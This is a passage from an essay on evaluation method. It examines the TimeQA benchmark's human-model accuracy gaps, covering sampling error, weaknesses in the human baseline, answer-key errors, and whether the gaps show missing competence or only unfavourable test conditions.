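All the gaps grow, and FiD's excess gap rises from 11.7 to 14.7 points. DeepSeek's log-odds now fall slightly less than FiD's, so the earlier reversal between the two models is gone.

The correction assumes that a solver declines whenever it does not know the answer, which is probably too strong. At the other extreme, a model that never declined would get every unanswerable question wrong. FiD's overall scores would then correspond to 69.4% and 55.1% on the answerable questions, a gap of 14.3 points.

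A simpler approach is to score answerable and unanswerable questions separately, as Chen and colleagues did in an appendix. FiD's accuracy on the unanswerable questions was 14 points higher than BigBird's in the easy version and 18 points higher in the hard one, a bigger lead than on the answerable questions. If those figures are for the best copy of each model on the test set, correctly declining to answer accounts for about 2.7 of the 4.4 points by which FiD beat BigBird on the hard questions. Chen and colleagues give no such breakdown for people.

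### Sampling error

*AdapTime* tested each model on 1,000 questions per split, and a different 1,000 would have given slightly different scores. The usual 95% margin of error for a gap between two separate samples is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of questions. For DeepSeek's scores of 85.3% and 75.6%, the margin is about 3.5 points, so its gap of 9.7 could plausibly be anything from 6 to 13. FiD's gap comes from about 3,000 questions per split and has a margin of 2.5 points.

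The gaps for DeepSeek and FiD differ by 4.0 points, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. In log-odds, they differ by 0.07, with a margin of error of 0.25. Both differences are smaller than their margins of error, so the data don't show which model has the larger gap.

These margins assume that every question is independent, but the full test sets have about four questions per entity in each split, all on the same page. One confusing page can cause several wrong answers, so each score is less certain than its margin indicates. Since both splits use the same pages, some of that extra uncertainty cancels out in the gap. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

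### The people behind the human score

Chen and colleagues asked paid online workers to answer test-set questions with a phrase from the passage, then compared the phrases with the answer key. The paper doesn't report how many workers took part, how many questions they answered, what instructions, pay or time they were given, or how often two workers agreed. It describes how workers were selected and gives a rate of $1 for a task of about five minutes, but only for the earlier job of checking facts.

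The number of questions people answered matters most. If they answered both full test sets, the human gap of 2.0 points has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. If they answered 100 questions from each, the margin is about 9 points. In that case, FiD's excess gap of 11.7 points would still exceed its margin of 9.3, but DeepSeek's excess gap of 7.7 would fall within its margin of 9.6.

Chen and colleagues also do not state whether the same people answered both kinds of question. Someone who has just worked out the observatory's list of directors for an easy question will answer the hard question about the same list much more quickly, while a model that starts afresh each time gets no such help. People also have disadvantages. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring, so researchers have to plan for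 fatigue only in people.

Pay can also affect effort. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering benchmark questions alone and with a chatbot, ran one pilot with a reward for correct answers and one without. Mean accuracy was higher with the reward in 19 of 27 comparisons on mathematics questions. The paper describes the improvement as small, and some of the comparisons involved help from a chatbot, so the result is only a rough guide to how better pay would have affected human accuracy on TimeQA.

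Low effort is a poor explanation for the small human gap. A worker in a hurry would be tempted to search for the date in the question, which works better on easy questions, so carelessness should have made the gap larger. An advantage that helped mainly with the hard questions, such as seeing the dates already highlighted, would be a more serious problem because it would shrink the gap. The workers who checked the facts saw highlighted dates, but the paper also doesn't say whether those who took the test did.

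Reporting standards now cover most of this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires reports to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, the testing conditions, the resources they could use, and any differences from the test the AI took. Developers who have no human baseline must explain why and describe another point of reference, such as expert judgment. TimeQA's human test would fall short on nearly every requirement, although it predates the standard by four years.

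### Human errors and faulty answer keys

Scored by exact match, people missed 11% of the easy questions and 13% of the hard ones. Some of these misses must be differences in wording, because partial credit raises the scores to 93.3 and 91.1. If the partly matching answers earned 0.6 of a mark on average, they would make up about 7% of the easy questions, and people would have given an entirely different answer on the other 4%.

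The rest could be human mistakes or mistakes in the answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) show how much people can disagree with a key. They had 117 people judge 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, collecting 2,685 responses. On average, people agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. One remark labeled unsupportive in the key got an average rating of 69.4 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive.

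Those benchmarks mostly concern irony, morality and social situations, where there may be no single right answer, so their rate of disagreement does not apply to questions about dates. But two sources of disagreement that Ying and colleagues distinguish also occur in TimeQA. Sometimes the evidence leaves the answer open, as with Oliver Bulleid's employer in February 1908, or people understand the task differently, as with the two readings of "before".

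Several independent answers to each question would help separate these cases. If most people give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is worth checking. If one person differs from both the key and everyone else, that person probably slipped. Scattered answers suggest that the question is ambiguous or very hard. Asking people to mark the sentence they relied on would help show which.

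Errors in the answer key have little effect on the gap in percentage points but a large effect on the gap in log-odds. Suppose, for illustration, that the key is wrong for 8% of the questions in each split, so a perfect reader would score 92%. Dividing the scores by 0.92 widens the human gap only from 2.0 to 2.2 points. In log-odds, the human gap grows from 0.19 to 0.53, almost as large as FiD's uncorrected 0.55, and DeepSeek's grows to 1.02. When scores are this close to the top, log-odds gaps deserve little weight unless the key's error rate is known.

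### Missing ability or unfavourable conditions

Suppose that the excess gap is real. Researchers still disagree about whether it shows that a model lacks an ability.

On one view, a model never had an ability if small changes to the question can make it fail. Tang (2026) takes this view of everyday reasoning in *BrainBench*. One question asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street, and models often recommend walking. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3% on 100 such questions. It scored 100% in five of the 20 categories and 40% in two others. Tang concludes that models use surface heuristics instead of reasoning.

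The errors fit that account, since short distances usually favour walking. But Tang did not formally measure how people answer these questions, which Tang calls trivially easy for humans. That assumption is risky, because people chose correctly only 71% of the time in Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday situations. Tang also writes that the models know a car has to be present for a repair but fail to use that knowledge. By the usual definitions in cognitive science, that would be a failure of performance, not competence.

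In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it does when tested (performance). Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They expect things to fall, but their poor control of their hands hides this knowledge. Firestone asks researchers to look for similar obstacles before concluding that a machine lacks an ability. They can give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or adapt the task to each.

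The size of a human-model gap can depend heavily on the test conditions, as work on nested sentences shows. In a sentence like "The keys that the guard near the gates holds are rusty", the reader has to connect "are" with "keys" despite the nouns "guard" and "gates" in between. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, recount that an earlier team found people better than language models at such sentences. The psychologist and AI researcher Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

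The people had been taught the task, so any objection that the examples taught it to the models applies equally to the original human scores.

On TimeQA, this argument applies only to conditions that do more harm on the hard questions, because a condition that lowers both scores equally, such as an awkward answer format, cannot produce an easy-hard gap in points. Lack of practice does not explain FiD's gap, since FiD trained on hard questions before the hard test. For GPT-4, having to answer at once is a more plausible explanation. Millière and Rathkopf count limits on computation among the conditions that can hide an ability, and a chain of thought closed most of GPT-4's gap, though partly by lowering its easy score. It closed much less of DeepSeek's gap, so having to answer at once does not explain most of DeepSeek's gap.

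It is harder to agree on which steps belong to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over models that could complete letter patterns such as ABC to ABE but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics took this as a lack of general reasoning by analogy. Defenders replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, a separate skill that the models performed badly without a tool. The same issue arises in TimeQA, where models may have to work out when a fact ended. Chen and colleagues include this step in what they want to test, so they would count a model as failing if it compares dates perfectly but cannot find them. For someone interested only in whether models rely on matching dates, that failure interferes with the measurement.

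With enough imagination, someone can blame any failure on the test conditions. Firestone's method guards against this, because a difference that remains under fair testing is more convincing. He cites nine image-recognition networks that learned to tell whether two shapes touched but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. Human eyesight could not explain people's advantage, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone concludes that the difference is probably deep.

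A model can also fail because it uses a method that retraining could change. Many image networks label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant because they rely on texture instead of shape. Firestone describes how such networks began to use shape after researchers retrained them on pictures in which texture gave no clue to the category. A gap caused by a surface cue may likewise show which method a model uses without showing that it could not learn another. The evidence for FiD is less encouraging, since it scored only 46.8% even after training on hard questions.

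People take shortcuts too. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) criticises a double standard in which researchers dismiss human errors as slips but treat models' errors as a lack of competence. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the underlying bias "anthropofabulation", judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he complains that critics hardly examine human scores, though they examine machine scores closely.

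This criticism applies to BrainBench more than to TimeQA, where Chen and colleagues compared the models with people's actual scores. If those people used the date shortcut, it helped them by only about 2 points more on the easy questions than on the hard ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against both reading human abilities into a model's output too readily and dismissing an ability because the model shows it in an unfamiliar way.

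### Old failures and current models

A gap is also specific to the model tested. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects to papers that cite the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. His main example is the version of SQuAD with distracting sentences. The best model in the original 2017 study fell from an F1 of 81 on ordinary SQuAD to 39 on this version. A year later BERT fell from 87 to 64, and in 2019 XLNet fell from 89 to 69. The drop had halved in two years, but later papers kept citing the 2017 result as a weakness of neural networks in general.

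Publishing delays make this worse. Bowman looked at ten papers that analysed language models, all from one 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. A reader who compares such papers with the latest announcements is comparing older models' failures with newer models' successes.

Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone built the test to trick that model or a similar one. TimeQA's 11.7-point excess gap was measured on FiD, a small system from 2020 that is far weaker than those of late 2026. Chen and colleagues did not choose the questions based on FiD's errors. The gap is therefore good evidence about FiD but poor evidence about language models in general.

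The best reply to Bowman is that a higher total score does not prove that a particular weakness has gone. GPT-4 outscored FiD on both splits and still had at least as large a gap. Researchers have to repeat the diagnostic test on a new model before concluding that it has the old weakness or that it doesn't.

### Does the gap measure reliance on the cue?

Psychologists would call this a question of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what its designers intend. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of benchmark papers offered evidence of it. They advise testing the other skills that a task requires separately and taking them into account. A researcher could ask a model when Maren Holt's term began and ended, then whether 1998 falls between 1994 and 2003, and finally who was director in 1998. A model that gets the first two right and the third wrong can find and compare the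 dates but does not do so when the question requires it. A model that gets the first wrong has trouble reading the page, so its failure on the third is not evidence of date matching.

A second check is to compare the gap with other tests of the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the two classic requirements, that measures of one ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from measures of other abilities (discriminant validity). If TimeQA's excess gap measures reliance on matching dates, the models with the largest gaps should also show the largest drop in performance when a researcher removes the matching date from the page without changing the facts. The size of the gap should correlate much less with how well models convert "Feb 1985" into a year or recognise an unanswerable question.

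Such a check needs many models tested on the same pages, with the same prompts and marking. Chen and colleagues tried shifting the dates on only their best models. The later scores come from studies with different texts and prompts, so combining them would mostly measure the differences between the studies.
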